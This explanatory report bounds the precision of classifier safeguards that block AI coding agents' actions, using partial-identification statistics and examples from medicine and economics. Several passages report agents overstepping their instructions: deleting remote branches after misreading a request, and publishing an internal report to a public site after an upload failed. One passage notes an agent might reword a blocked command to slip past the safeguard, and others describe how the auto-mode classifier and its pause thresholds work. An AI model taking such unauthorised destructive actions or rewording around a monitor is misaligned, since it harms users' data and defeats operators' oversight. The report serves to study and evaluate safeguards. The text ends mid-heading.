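# Bounding the precision of safeguards that block AI agents' actions

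## Why the outcome of a blocked action is missing

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by proposing a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending data to a server. Some of those actions do damage, so developers add a safeguard that either lets each proposed action run or blocks it. Operators will want to know the precision of the safeguard's blocks, which is the share that stopped something harmful. Precision is hard to measure because a blocked action never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. Bounding the precision means finding the lowest and highest values consistent with the records, then asking which assumptions or experiments would narrow that range.

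Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a programmer who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a code repository, and some exist only on the programmer's own machine while others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern to select some of them and issues a command to delete them. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. That check would stop the deletion because the request was vague, deleting the branches is destructive and irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local ones.

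None of the three reasons shows whether the block prevented harm. If the team had merged all the selected branches long ago, deleting them would have done no harm. If one of them held a colleague's unfinished work and no other copy existed, the command would have destroyed that work. Anthropic adapted the example from an internal incident log, whose entries include an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. In that incident, someone could check what was lost. When the safeguard blocks the command, the branches stay where they are, and the record contains the command and the reason for the denial, but not what the deletion would have done.

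### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation gives the order in which Claude Code treats each proposed action. The user's rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular actions come first, with some exceptions. Next, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, apart from a list of protected files. Everything else, mostly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier, a separate language model that returns a verdict of block or allow. As Anthropic described it, the classifier works in two passes. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes or no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second runs only on actions that the filter flags. It goes over the same input with step-by-step reasoning and can clear the action. The input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.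 Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary and the output of its tools so that the agent's justifications and hostile text in web pages can't sway the verdict.

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the reason is just the name of the rule that the action matched. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, and the agent may then retry it.

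Some actions are blocked because information is missing, not because there is any sign of danger. When Anthropic's server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action rather than run it unreviewed. By default, the classifier also blocks a forced delete whose target is a shell variable that the conversation never assigns, because it cannot determine what the command would delete. Anthropic notes that this block clears once the agent writes out the full path. The log includes these blocks alongside the others.

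A log of blocked actions doesn't show what would have happened without the blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent's fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Most readers will agree that this block did some good, but they are imagining what would have followed. The harm would have depended on what the report contained and who found it. The same post cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions contained a classifier denial, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". The 10% shows how often the safeguard acted, but a safeguard that blocked actions at random could produce the same figure.

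### Harmful and unauthorised are different labels

Discussions of blocked actions often mix two labels, "would have caused harm" and "was not authorised by the user". The classifier in auto mode relies heavily on the second. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which Anthropic calls deliberately conservative.

An unauthorised action can be harmless, and an authorised one can be harmful. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier blocks this because the user never named that job. If the agent guessed right, though, the deletion was what the user wanted, so the block was correct about authorisation but prevented no harm. Conversely, a user may explicitly order the deletion of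 a database table in the mistaken belief that nobody uses it, which makes the action authorised but harmful. When Anthropic reviewed real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, it had a model grade each one from 0 to 10 on two separate scales. One measured the severity of harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database and 10 meant irreversible damage to the whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic used separate scales to distinguish harm the user had requested from harm the agent had caused with less direction.

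A reviewer can often tell from the transcript whether the user authorised an action, whether it was blocked or allowed. Whether the action would have caused harm depends on facts outside the transcript, such as what the branches contained. A team could therefore correctly label every one of its blocks for authorisation and still not know how many of them prevented harm.

### The quantities, and an invented log

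B is 1 if the safeguard blocks an action and 0 if it allows it. H, the action's *harm if executed*, is 1 if running the action would cause harm and 0 if it would not. Every proposed action has a value of H, whether or not it runs, but we observe H only for allowed actions.

In a hypothetical log, an agent proposes 100,000 actions. The safeguard blocks 500 and allows 99,500, and 199 of the allowed actions (0.2%, author's arithmetic) turn out to be harmful. The allowed actions include both those the classifier clears and those an allow rule passes without any check. The example assumes that somebody notices every harm an allowed action does, but in practice harm can be discovered late or never.

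Let h be the number of the 500 blocked actions that would have caused harm. Each of the usual measures of a safeguard depends on h, which the log does not contain. The author calculated the values in the last column of the table.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Block precision, P(H=1 given B=1) | Share of blocked actions that would have caused harm | h / 500 |
| Prevented harm, P(H=1 and B=1) | Share of all actions that the safeguard blocked and that would have caused harm | h / 100,000 |
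| Base rate of harm, P(H=1) | Share of all proposed actions that would cause harm if executed | (199 + h) / 100,000 |
| Recall, P(B=1 given H=1) | Share of all harmful actions that the safeguard blocked | h / (199 + h) |
| False positive rate, P(B=1 given H=0) | Share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocked | (500 − h) / (99,801 − h) |

Prevented harm can also be measured as a number of actions, h. The false negative rate, another common measure, is one minus recall.

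People often confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that are blocked, with one minus the precision, which is the share of blocks that stopped nothing harmful. If h were 100, precision would be 20%, and 400 of the 500 blocks would have stopped nothing harmful. Those 400 would be 80% of the blocks but only about 0.4% of the 99,701 harmless actions (author's arithmetic). When harmless actions are this numerous, a safeguard can have a very low false positive rate even though most of its blocks are mistaken. Anthropic publishes a false positive rate and a false negative rate for auto mode, measured on labelled test actions, neither of which is a precision.

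The definitions simplify by assuming that a blocked action does no harm and that the agent does not achieve the same result another way. If the agent rewords the command and it gets through with the same effect, the block only delayed the harm, and the prevented harm is smaller than h. If retries are also blocked, the log contains several rows for a single attempt, so 500 blocks may represent far fewer than 500 separate dangers.

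### Selective labels

A judge who rules on bail creates the same kind of gap, because the court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term *selective labels* for data in which an earlier decision determined which cases have a recorded outcome. Judges choose whom to release, so released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. Judges also act on factors that no dataset records, some of which bear on how defendants behave after release. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. To evaluate algorithms despite it, the paper uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others.

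Lending has the same problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes consulting for a company that wanted to automate decisions on small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When the officer had refused an application that the algorithm would have approved, no loan was made, so there was no repayment record. D'Amour calls this second group of cases an ambiguous set. In the invented log, the ambiguous set is the 500 blocked actions. The log already holds the outcomes of the additional actions a stricter safeguard would block, but not of the blocked actions a looser one would release. The simplification about blocked actions also applies to loans, since the outcome of a refused loan is known by definition and the analysis concerns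 only what would have happened if the lender had approved it.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) formalizes this problem. Each case has a true label, but the dataset records it only if the decision let the case through. Measuring how often a prediction is wrong on the labelled cases estimates the error rate among those cases, which can differ from the error rate among all cases however large the dataset becomes. The labelled cases would stand in for the others only if one could adjust for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of getting through. The data typically omit part of what influenced the decision.

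The 0.2% harm rate in the invented log has the same limitation. It is a good estimate of how often allowed actions do harm, but we can apply it to the blocked actions only if we assume the safeguard picked those 500 without regard to danger, which a useful safeguard would not do. We expect the blocked actions to be worse than the allowed ones, but that expectation relies on trusting the safeguard, whose performance is in question.

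### Why a longer log does not help

The gap shows up in a single equation, which holds for any log:

P(H=1) = P(H=1 given B=0) × P(B=0) + P(H=1 given B=1) × P(B=1)

The base rate of harm is the average of the harm rates among allowed and blocked actions, weighted by each group's share of all actions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, uses the general form of this equation to analyze selectively observed data. In the invented log, base rate = 0.002 × 0.995 + precision × 0.005 (author's arithmetic). Every number on the right except the precision comes from the log, so the equation has two unknowns, the precision and the base rate, and cannot determine either.

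A longer log reduces only one of the two kinds of uncertainty here. The 0.2% is estimated from a finite number of actions, so it has *sampling uncertainty*. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17% to 0.23%, and with a log ten times as long and the same rate of harm it would run from about 0.19% to 0.21% (author's arithmetic, treating the actions as independent). The other kind of uncertainty comes from the missing outcomes of blocked actions, and it would remain because the longer log would contain 5,000 blocked actions, all with missing outcomes.

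Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated problems caused by the variability of finite samples from problems of identification, which would remain even if one knew the full probability distribution of the observations. Manski's simple example is missing outcomes, because a larger sample adds missing observations along with the observed ones. Molinari illustrates this with a survey that Manski discussed in 1989, in which researchers interview homeless people and try to find them again six months later to see who has a home. If they cannot locate a fifth of the sample, interviewing ten times as many people will, other things equal, still leave a fifth unlocated. Better data, with fewer people missing, would help.

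A quantity is *partially identified* if even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it only to a range, called its *identification interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink with more such data, and it has no confidence level. Its middle is no more likely than its ends, because every value inside it fits the data equally well. For example, the log would be identical whether 20 or 400 of the 500 blocked actions would have caused harm.

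An identification interval depends on assumptions as well as data, and a strong enough assumption can shrink it to a point. The usual assumption is that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Applied to the whole invented log, it would set block precision at 0.2%, or one harmful action among the 500 (author's arithmetic). A less crude variant compares only actions with the same recorded features, but Molinari observes that it cannot be refuted, because the outcomes that could contradict it are the missing ones. Manski finds such assumptions rarely credible for passively observed data, though he makes an exception for an ideal randomised experiment in which everyone complies and nobody drops out. He also states a general "law of decreasing credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions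 behind them grow stronger. Any single figure for the precision of the 500 blocks that is based on the log alone therefore depends on an assumption about what the blocked actions would have done.

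## What the logs alone establish about block precision

An operator who makes no assumptions about the 500 blocked actions can still compute the answer for every possible value of h, the number that would have caused harm, and report the range. The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that analysis should start this way. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) cite his papers as the foundation of their work on selective labels in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*.

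### The case for assuming nothing

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, applied the idea to the Minneapolis survey of homeless people mentioned earlier. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in late December 1985 and later found 64 of them again, 21 of whom had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share housed was 21 in 106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63 in 106, or 59%. For women the range was 10% to 65%, wider because the interviewers lost touch with a larger share of them, 17 of 31. Manski warned that the samples were small, but the logic does not depend on their size, and the range holds regardless of why people were hard to find.

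Economists of the time usually wanted one number. A popular way to get it was to model the hidden factors behind both the outcome and whether it was observed, and to assume that those factors followed a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions). Fitting such a model to the invented log would give a single figure for block precision, but that figure would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution because the log has no outcome for any blocked action. Manski reported that small errors in such models could produce large biases, and concluded that the model "trades one set of assumptions for another."

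People who disagree about everything else can accept a range that rests on no assumptions. An engineer who thinks the safeguard stops disasters daily and a colleague who thinks it only gets in the way must both agree that h lies between 0 and 500. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible (the "law of decreasing credibility"), so the analyst should add assumptions one at a time. Readers can then see what each one contributes and stop when they no longer believe them. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, describes a "vast middle ground" between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number.

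### Deriving the worst-case bounds

The equation given earlier for the invented log is base rate = 0.002 × 0.995 + precision × 0.005. Precision must lie between 0 and 1. A precision of 0 gives a base rate of 0.199%, and a precision of 1 adds the whole block rate of 0.5%, giving 0.699% (author's arithmetic). Manski (1990) applied the same step to the effects of treatments, where nobody sees how a patient would have done on the treatment they did not get. In both cases the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, so an operator can calculate it from the block rate without any data on harms.

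Varying h from 0 to 500 in the formulas tabulated earlier gives the ranges of the other measures. All figures here are the author's arithmetic. Prevented harm equals h, so it ranges from 0 to 500 actions, or 0 to 0.5% of all actions. As h increases, recall rises from 0 to 500/699, or 71.5%, and the false positive rate falls from 0.50% to 0. These *worst-case bounds* cannot be tightened using the log alone, because none of its records rules out any value of h from 0 to 500.

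Because h is the only unknown, its value determines precision, recall and the false positive rate together, so the ends of their ranges can't be combined freely. A precision of 100% comes with a recall of 71.5% and a false positive rate of 0, and a precision of 0 comes with a recall of 0 and a false positive rate of 0.50%.

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski used such bounds to limit the size of a treatment's effect, but could not in general determine its direction. Here the direction looks settled because of the simplifying assumption that a blocked action does no harm, which means prevented harm cannot be negative. If blocking can do damage, for example by stopping a repair halfway, the safeguard's net effect could be negative.

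### Why a low block rate fixes the false positive rate but not the precision

The false positive rate is the number of mistaken blocks divided by the number of harmless actions, and the operator has already seen 99,301 harmless actions run. Because the safeguard blocked only 500 actions, about half a percent of the total, its false positive rate cannot be much above half a percent even if every block was a mistake. A safeguard that chose its 500 blocks at random would have about the same rate.

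Block precision is calculated over the 500 blocked actions, and the operator has seen none of their outcomes. The equivalent question in Minneapolis is what share of the 42 men whom nobody could find had a home, and the survey cannot narrow that share at all. In his 2026 paper on inductive risk, Manski calls a quantity partially identified only when the data and assumptions confine it to something smaller than the logical range of possibilities. By that definition, the log partially identifies the base rate, prevented harm, recall and the false positive rate, but not block precision, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

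A longer log would let us estimate the upper bound on recall more precisely. That bound depends on the count of 199 harmful allowed actions, and given the sampling error in that count, the bound's true value could be anywhere from about 69% to 74% (author's arithmetic). A longer log would not narrow the precision range, which runs from 0 to 1 by definition.

Recording more about each action doesn't help either. Suppose the log also records the type of action, and 300 of the 500 blocks were deletions, 150 were network calls and 50 were something else. The precision for each type lies between 0 and 100%, so their weighted average does too. Splitting the blocks into a thousand finer types would give the same result. In his 2003 book, Manski makes the general point that observing a further characteristic of each case has no identifying power until someone combines it with an assumption. One such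 assumption would be that blocked deletions are as harmful as allowed deletions from the same kind of directory. That may well be true, but the extra data in the log doesn't establish it.

### When harm has a size

Counting every harmful action as 1 gives the loss of a scratch file the same weight as the loss of a production database. Let L be the loss an action would cause if executed, and M the largest possible value of L. The loss prevented per proposed action then lies between 0 and P(B=1) × M, the block rate times the largest possible loss. For the invented log, that range is 0 to 0.05 points per proposed action on the 0-to-10 severity scale that Anthropic used to grade sessions (author's arithmetic). Adding up points on this scale assumes that a 10 is exactly twice as bad as a 5.

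The range for the average prevented loss in dollars depends almost entirely on M, the largest possible loss. If an agent works in a sealed test environment that would cost $2,000 to rebuild, the average prevented loss is between $0 and $10 per proposed action. If it holds credentials to systems whose destruction would cost $2 million, the upper limit is $10,000 (author's arithmetic). If nobody can name a largest loss, the range has no upper limit, and the worst-case bound on the average is useless. An operator who reduces what the agent can reach lowers M and so narrows the range, without learning anything more about the blocked actions.

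An operator who cannot name M can still bound how often large losses occur. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski imagines moving a small fraction of cases that lie above some threshold further and further out. The average grows without limit, but the share of cases below the threshold stays the same. So the share of all proposed actions that the safeguard blocked and that would have cost more than $10,000 is between 0 and 0.5%, whether or not losses have a ceiling (author's arithmetic). For a safeguard meant mainly to stop rare disasters, that share may be a more sensible target than an average that one disaster could dominate.

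### Adding the weakest assumptions

The mildest useful assumption is that blocked actions are at least as likely to be harmful as allowed ones. Economists call this kind of assumption *monotone selection*. It means the safeguard does no worse than blocking at random. Precision must then be at least 0.2%, the harm rate among allowed actions, which narrows the range from 0–100% to 0.2–100% (author's arithmetic).

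Few people would reject the assumption that blocked actions are at least as risky as allowed ones, though it could fail if the classifier blocks routine commands that look dangerous while the harmful ones look ordinary. Because allowed actions are so rarely harmful, the assumption sets only a very low lower bound on block precision, and it sets no upper bound.

Knowing the base rate narrows the range for precision much more. Suppose the operator once ran the safeguard in a mode that logged its verdicts but let every action run, and concluded from that period that between 0.3% and 0.5% of proposed actions cause harm. That is 300 to 500 harmful actions in 100,000. Since 199 of them were allowed, the other 101 to 301 must have been blocked, so precision is between 20% and 60%. The table gives the resulting range for each measure (author's arithmetic).

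| Quantity | No assumption | Blocked at least as risky as allowed | Base rate 0.3% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block precision | 0 to 100% | 0.2% to 100% | 20% to 60% |
| Prevented harm (actions) | 0 to 500 | 1 to 500 | 101 to 301 |
| Base rate of harm | 0.199% to 0.699% | 0.2% to 0.699% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Recall | 0 to 71.5% | 0.5% to 71.5% | 34% to 60% |
| False positive rate | 0 to 0.50% | 0 to 0.50% | 0.20% to 0.40% |

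A range of 0.2 percentage points in the base rate became a range of 40 points in precision because calculating precision involves dividing by the block rate of 0.005, which multiplies any error in the base rate by 200. To estimate the base rate to within 0.1 points either way, as in the example, an operator would need a logging-only period of roughly 15,000 actions. Estimating precision to within 5 points either way would take about 245,000 actions. Close to a thousand of those would be harmful, and the operator would have to let them all run. These figures are the author's arithmetic and assume that actions are independent and the base rate is about 0.4%.

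If the safeguard recorded its verdicts during a period when it let every action through, the operator may not need the base rate, because they can measure the harm rate directly among the actions it would have blocked. The base rate is useful if the classifier has changed since then. It depends on the agent, its users and their tasks, so it can still apply to a new version of the classifier. It won't apply to a new agent, and it may not apply even to the same agent once blocking is switched on, because a blocked agent tries something else and so proposes actions it would never have proposed during the logging period.

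The two assumptions also differ in whether the log can refute them. In his 2003 book, Manski separates assumptions about the missing outcomes, which no data of the same kind can refute, from assumptions about the whole population, which data sometimes can. Monotone selection concerns only the blocked actions, so no log can refute it, but a log can sometimes refute a claimed base rate, which concerns all actions. If the logging period had suggested a base rate of 1%, the worst-case ceiling of 0.699% would show that something was wrong. The agent might have become safer, or people might be overlooking harm in the current log. Unnoticed harm also changes the worst-case figures. If operators had spotted only half the harmful allowed actions, the true number would be 398 and recall could not exceed about 56% (author's arithmetic).

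Facts about a whole population can narrow bounds in other selected samples too. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias*, used facts about the British population to narrow their bounds on the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a large health study whose volunteers differ from other Britons in education, health and age. They also allowed for error in estimates of those outside facts, which the 20% to 60% range does not. In an example they contrived to show the danger, a "95%" interval that treated an estimated constraint as exact contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Even without outside facts, some common estimates of bounds are too narrow in small samples, according to *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*. A base rate of "0.3% to 0.5%" should therefore allow for sampling error in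 the logging period and for changes since then.

### Patients whom nobody checks

Medical testing has the same problem. To measure a test's accuracy, doctors must compare it with a definitive check, such as a biopsy, which is often unpleasant, risky or expensive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Patients who test positive will most likely have their coronary arteries imaged, while those who test negative will not, unless something else points to disease. Researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. One review cited there found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

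*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Seventy-five of those agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in 5. Among only the people who have biopsies, the scan finds 91% of cancers (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and correctly clears 58% of people without cancer (its *specificity*, or one minus the false positive rate).

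The worst-case calculation includes the 25 people with abnormal scans and the 360 with normal scans who had no biopsy. If all 360 had cancer and none of the 25 did, sensitivity would be 12%. If all 25 had cancer and none of the 360 did, it would be 94%. Specificity would be 41% in the first case and 94% in the second (author's arithmetic). As with the log, not every combination of values within these ranges is possible. Sensitivity can be 12% only if nearly everyone with a normal scan has cancer, and specificity then can't exceed 58%.

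The scan's precision, which doctors call its *positive predictive value*, can be bounded much more tightly. Between 50 and 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, so the precision is between 50% and 75%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of normal scans that are correct, could be anywhere from 9% to 99% (author's arithmetic). Doctors follow up the patients whom the test flags, so they know a good deal about its precision and little about what it misses. A safeguard's operator is in the opposite position, because they learn what happens after the actions it lets through and nothing about the ones it flags.

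The usual correction assumes that people with normal scans who had no biopsy had cancer at the same rate as the 40 who had one. Five in 40 is 12.5%, which implies 45 more cancers among the other 360 and, after the same step for abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 57% (author's arithmetic). This estimate depends on just five patients. It would be about 62% with four and about 53% with six. In the study's simulations, such corrections were inadequate when there were few false negatives, as there are with any good test. This problem is separate from whether the 40 resembled the 360.

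During the COVID-19 pandemic, Manski used the base rate to bound what a positive antibody test meant. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he points out that studies of tests report sensitivity and specificity, while patients want the predictive values, which are hard to measure. Calculating predictive values from sensitivity and specificity requires the share of people who have had the disease. According to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), Manski took sensitivity and specificity as known, bounded that share, and calculated the resulting range of predictive values.

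Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and somewhere between 1% and 10% of the people tested have been infected (invented figures). A positive result is right 15% of the time if the infection rate is 1%, and 67% of the time if it is 10%. A negative result is right at least 98.8% of the time in either case (author's arithmetic). A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely the result is to be right, and that, like block precision, depends heavily on the base rate.

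The monotone assumption worked better for pandemic testing than it does for the log. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, bounded the share of a population infected by 6 April 2020. Health services had by then tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Without assumptions about untested people, the range covered more than 98 percentage points in each place. The paper then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because the rules for getting a test generally required symptoms or close contact with a case. Combined with a range for the test's rate of missed infections and the fact that the number ever infected cannot fall over time, this assumption narrowed the ranges to 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

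The same kind of assumption cut the range nearly in half in the pandemic but narrows it by only 0.2 points here. Pandemic officials had observed the riskier group, so its infection rate was an upper bound on the rate in the unobserved group. The operator has observed the safer group, so that group's harm rate gives only a lower bound on the harm rate of the blocked actions, and this bound is close to zero.

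Manski and Molinari assumed a range for the test's predictive value. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) argues for limits on sensitivity and on how selectively people were tested instead, because these, unlike a range for predictive value, can be set without assuming something about how common the disease is. Assuming a range for block precision raises the same problem. In the log, base rate = 0.199% + 0.5% × precision (author's arithmetic), so an engineer who assumes that at least half of the blocks were right also assumes that at least 0.449% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, and should ask whether that is believable.

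### The objection that such bounds are useless

Many researchers find these ranges too wide to bother with. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting values too large to be useful. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* call bounds "extremely powerful" but "quite limited in practice". An operator might also find it useless to hear that between none and all of last month's blocks were worth the interruption.

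Manski argues that the width of the range is itself a finding. If well-supported assumptions leave a wide range, the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion, and a narrower range would require assumptions with less support. He attributes the demand for exact numbers to incentives. Science rewards strong findings and the public rewards simple recommendations, so researchers adopt assumptions they couldn't defend. *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition* (2026) adds that researchers measure and report statistical imprecision, while the norm is to assume that the data are of high quality. A dashboard would follow that norm if it reported a confidence interval for the harm rate of allowed actions but ignored the 500 missing outcomes.

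Even a wide range can rule out some claims. On 6 April 2020, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections in Italy had died, and Manski and Molinari could show that the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6%. In the invented log, the safeguard cannot have caught nine in ten harmful actions, because with 199 misses it would have had to block 1,791 harmful actions, and it blocked only 500 actions of any kind. It also cannot have blocked as much as 5% of harmless actions (author's arithmetic). Both conclusions about the safeguard hold without any assumptions about the classifier.

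For block precision, though, the objection is correct as far as the log alone goes, because a range of 0 to 100% excludes nothing. Manski's defence then has to rest on what the operator does next. He warns that researchers who can't get a credible number for the quantity they care about often switch to another one that they can estimate well, and so "sacrifice relevance for certitude". Operators of safeguards could make the same switch, either to the false positive rate, which a low block rate guarantees will look good, or to whether the user authorised the action.

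Manski recommends making decisions using the whole range rather than waiting for a single number. One such rule is minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Choosing among assumptions of intermediate strength is harder. Manski concedes that the law of decreasing credibility provides no method for judging how credible any one assumption is. Two operators could accept his argument, look at the same logging-only period from last spring, and still disagree about whether a base rate of 0.3% to 0.5% describes the agent they are running today.

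## Limiting how far hidden information drove the blocks

The worst-case range for block precision runs from 0 to 100% because it puts no limit on unmeasured confounding, which is hidden information that affects both the safeguard's verdict and whether the action is harmful. For example, the classifier may have read a user's message saying that a folder holds the only copy of some results, while the analyst's log records only the type of command and the directory. Some confounding of this kind is almost certain, but unlimited confounding is much less plausible, because it would let the safeguard pick out every harmful action, or every harmless one, from a set of actions that look identical in the log. Many statisticians therefore cap the strength of the confounding and calculate the range of precision that is possible under that cap.

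It is risky to assume that there is no hidden influence at all. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) gives an example from medicine. A 1990 review of observational studies found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial of one carotenoid, beta carotene, found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%). The most likely explanation is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, and that adjusting for recorded differences removed only part of that advantage.

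### Cornfield, Rosenbaum and Tan

In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because a genetic predisposition could lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that, to explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people found plausible. Their calculation needed no data on the gene. If smoking did nothing, smokers could have more cancer only because more of them carried the predisposition, so the relative gap in carriers would have to be at least as large as the relative gap in cancer. Zhao and colleagues call this the first formal *sensitivity analysis* of an observational study, meaning a calculation of how far a conclusion depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the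 data. Cornfield's analysis covered only yes-or-no outcomes and ignored sampling error.

Paul Rosenbaum extended the idea from 1987 onwards, for studies that pair each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded characteristics. His model has one sensitivity parameter, usually written Γ and here G. Applied to a safeguard, the model assumes that if two actions have the same recorded features, the odds of a block on one are at most G times the odds on the other. The odds are the chance of a block divided by the chance of no block. With G = 1, the two actions were equally likely to be blocked. With G = 2, if one had a 20% chance of being blocked (odds of 1 to 4), the other had at most a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2).

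Zhiqiang Tan's *marginal sensitivity model* (2006) compares each action with the average of its look-alikes, the actions with the same recorded features. It assumes that learning the hidden information about an action would multiply or divide its odds of a block by at most a fixed factor. This cap is usually written Λ, but this report calls it L from here on and no longer uses L for the size of a loss. If the safeguard blocks 20% of the actions with a given set of recorded features and L = 2, any one of them could have a chance of a block anywhere from 11% to 33% (author's arithmetic). The odds of two look-alikes can differ by a factor of up to L squared, because one can have L times the average odds and the other can have the average odds divided by L.

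Unlike the joint normal model mentioned earlier, neither model describes the hidden information, such as how many hidden factors there are or how they work. Freidling and Zhao (2023) point out in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* that experts find it much easier to give a plausible range for a sensitivity parameter than an exact value. An analyst who prefers exact specifications usually tries a few and hopes the conclusion would hold under the others.

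### What a cap implies for the blocked actions

Suppose that 500 of the actions in the invented log are deletions with the same recorded features. The safeguard blocked 100 of them and allowed 400. Of the allowed deletions, 40 did harm, so their harm rate, m, is 10%. Let p be the precision of the 100 blocks. All figures for this group are the author's arithmetic.

Tan's cap applies to the harmful deletions first. The safeguard blocked 100p harmful deletions and allowed 40, so the odds of a block on a harmful deletion are 100p to 40. For the whole group they are 100 to 400. Dividing the first by the second gives p/0.10, or in general p/m. The cap therefore requires p/m to lie between 1/L and L. The same division for harmless deletions gives (1 − p)/(1 − m), which must also lie between 1/L and L. Both conditions have to hold, so

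max(m/L, 1 − L(1 − m)) ≤ p ≤ min(Lm, 1 − (1 − m)/L).

Within a group of look-alikes, the range for precision depends only on the cap and the harm rate of the allowed actions, not on the block rate.

Rosenbaum's cap requires the odds of a block on a harmful deletion, divided by the odds on a harmless one, to lie between 1/G and G. This ratio equals the odds of harm among blocked deletions divided by the odds of harm among allowed ones. Allowed deletions have odds of harm of 1:9, so with G = 5 the odds for blocked deletions must lie between 1:45 and 5:9, which means a precision between about 2% and 36%.

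| Cap (L or G) | Precision under Tan's model | Precision under Rosenbaum's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | 5.3% to 18.2% |
| 5 | 2% to 50% | 2.2% to 35.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% to 95.5% | 0.6% to 69.0% |

A cap of 1 brings back the assumption that outcomes are missing at random within the group. As the cap grows, both ranges approach the worst case of 0 to 100%. The same cap is a stricter assumption in Rosenbaum's model than in Tan's. Zhao and colleagues prove this in general for hidden influences that fit the observed data. They also prove that Tan's model with the square root of a cap is stricter than Rosenbaum's with the cap itself.

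At L = 20, the first upper limit, Lm, is 200%, which rules out nothing. The limit is 95.5% because hidden information can reduce a harmless deletion's odds of being blocked by at most a factor of 20, so at least 4.5 of the 100 blocks must have stopped harmless deletions.

An operator can also start with a claim and calculate how strong hidden information's effect must be to overturn it, as Cornfield did. The claim that fewer than half of these 100 blocks prevented harm holds under Tan's model for every L below 5 and under Rosenbaum's for every G below 9, so 5 and 9 are its *breakdown values*. Two engineers who disagree about the claim can then argue about whether hidden information could have made a harmful deletion's odds of a block five times the group's average. They can't tell from the log which values of L are more believable.

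The cap applies only to blocked actions that have allowed look-alikes. If the other 400 blocks in the log have none, nothing limits their precision, and at L = 5 between 2 and 450 of all 500 blocked actions were harmful, a precision of 0.4% to 90%.

### Why a good safeguard can break the cap

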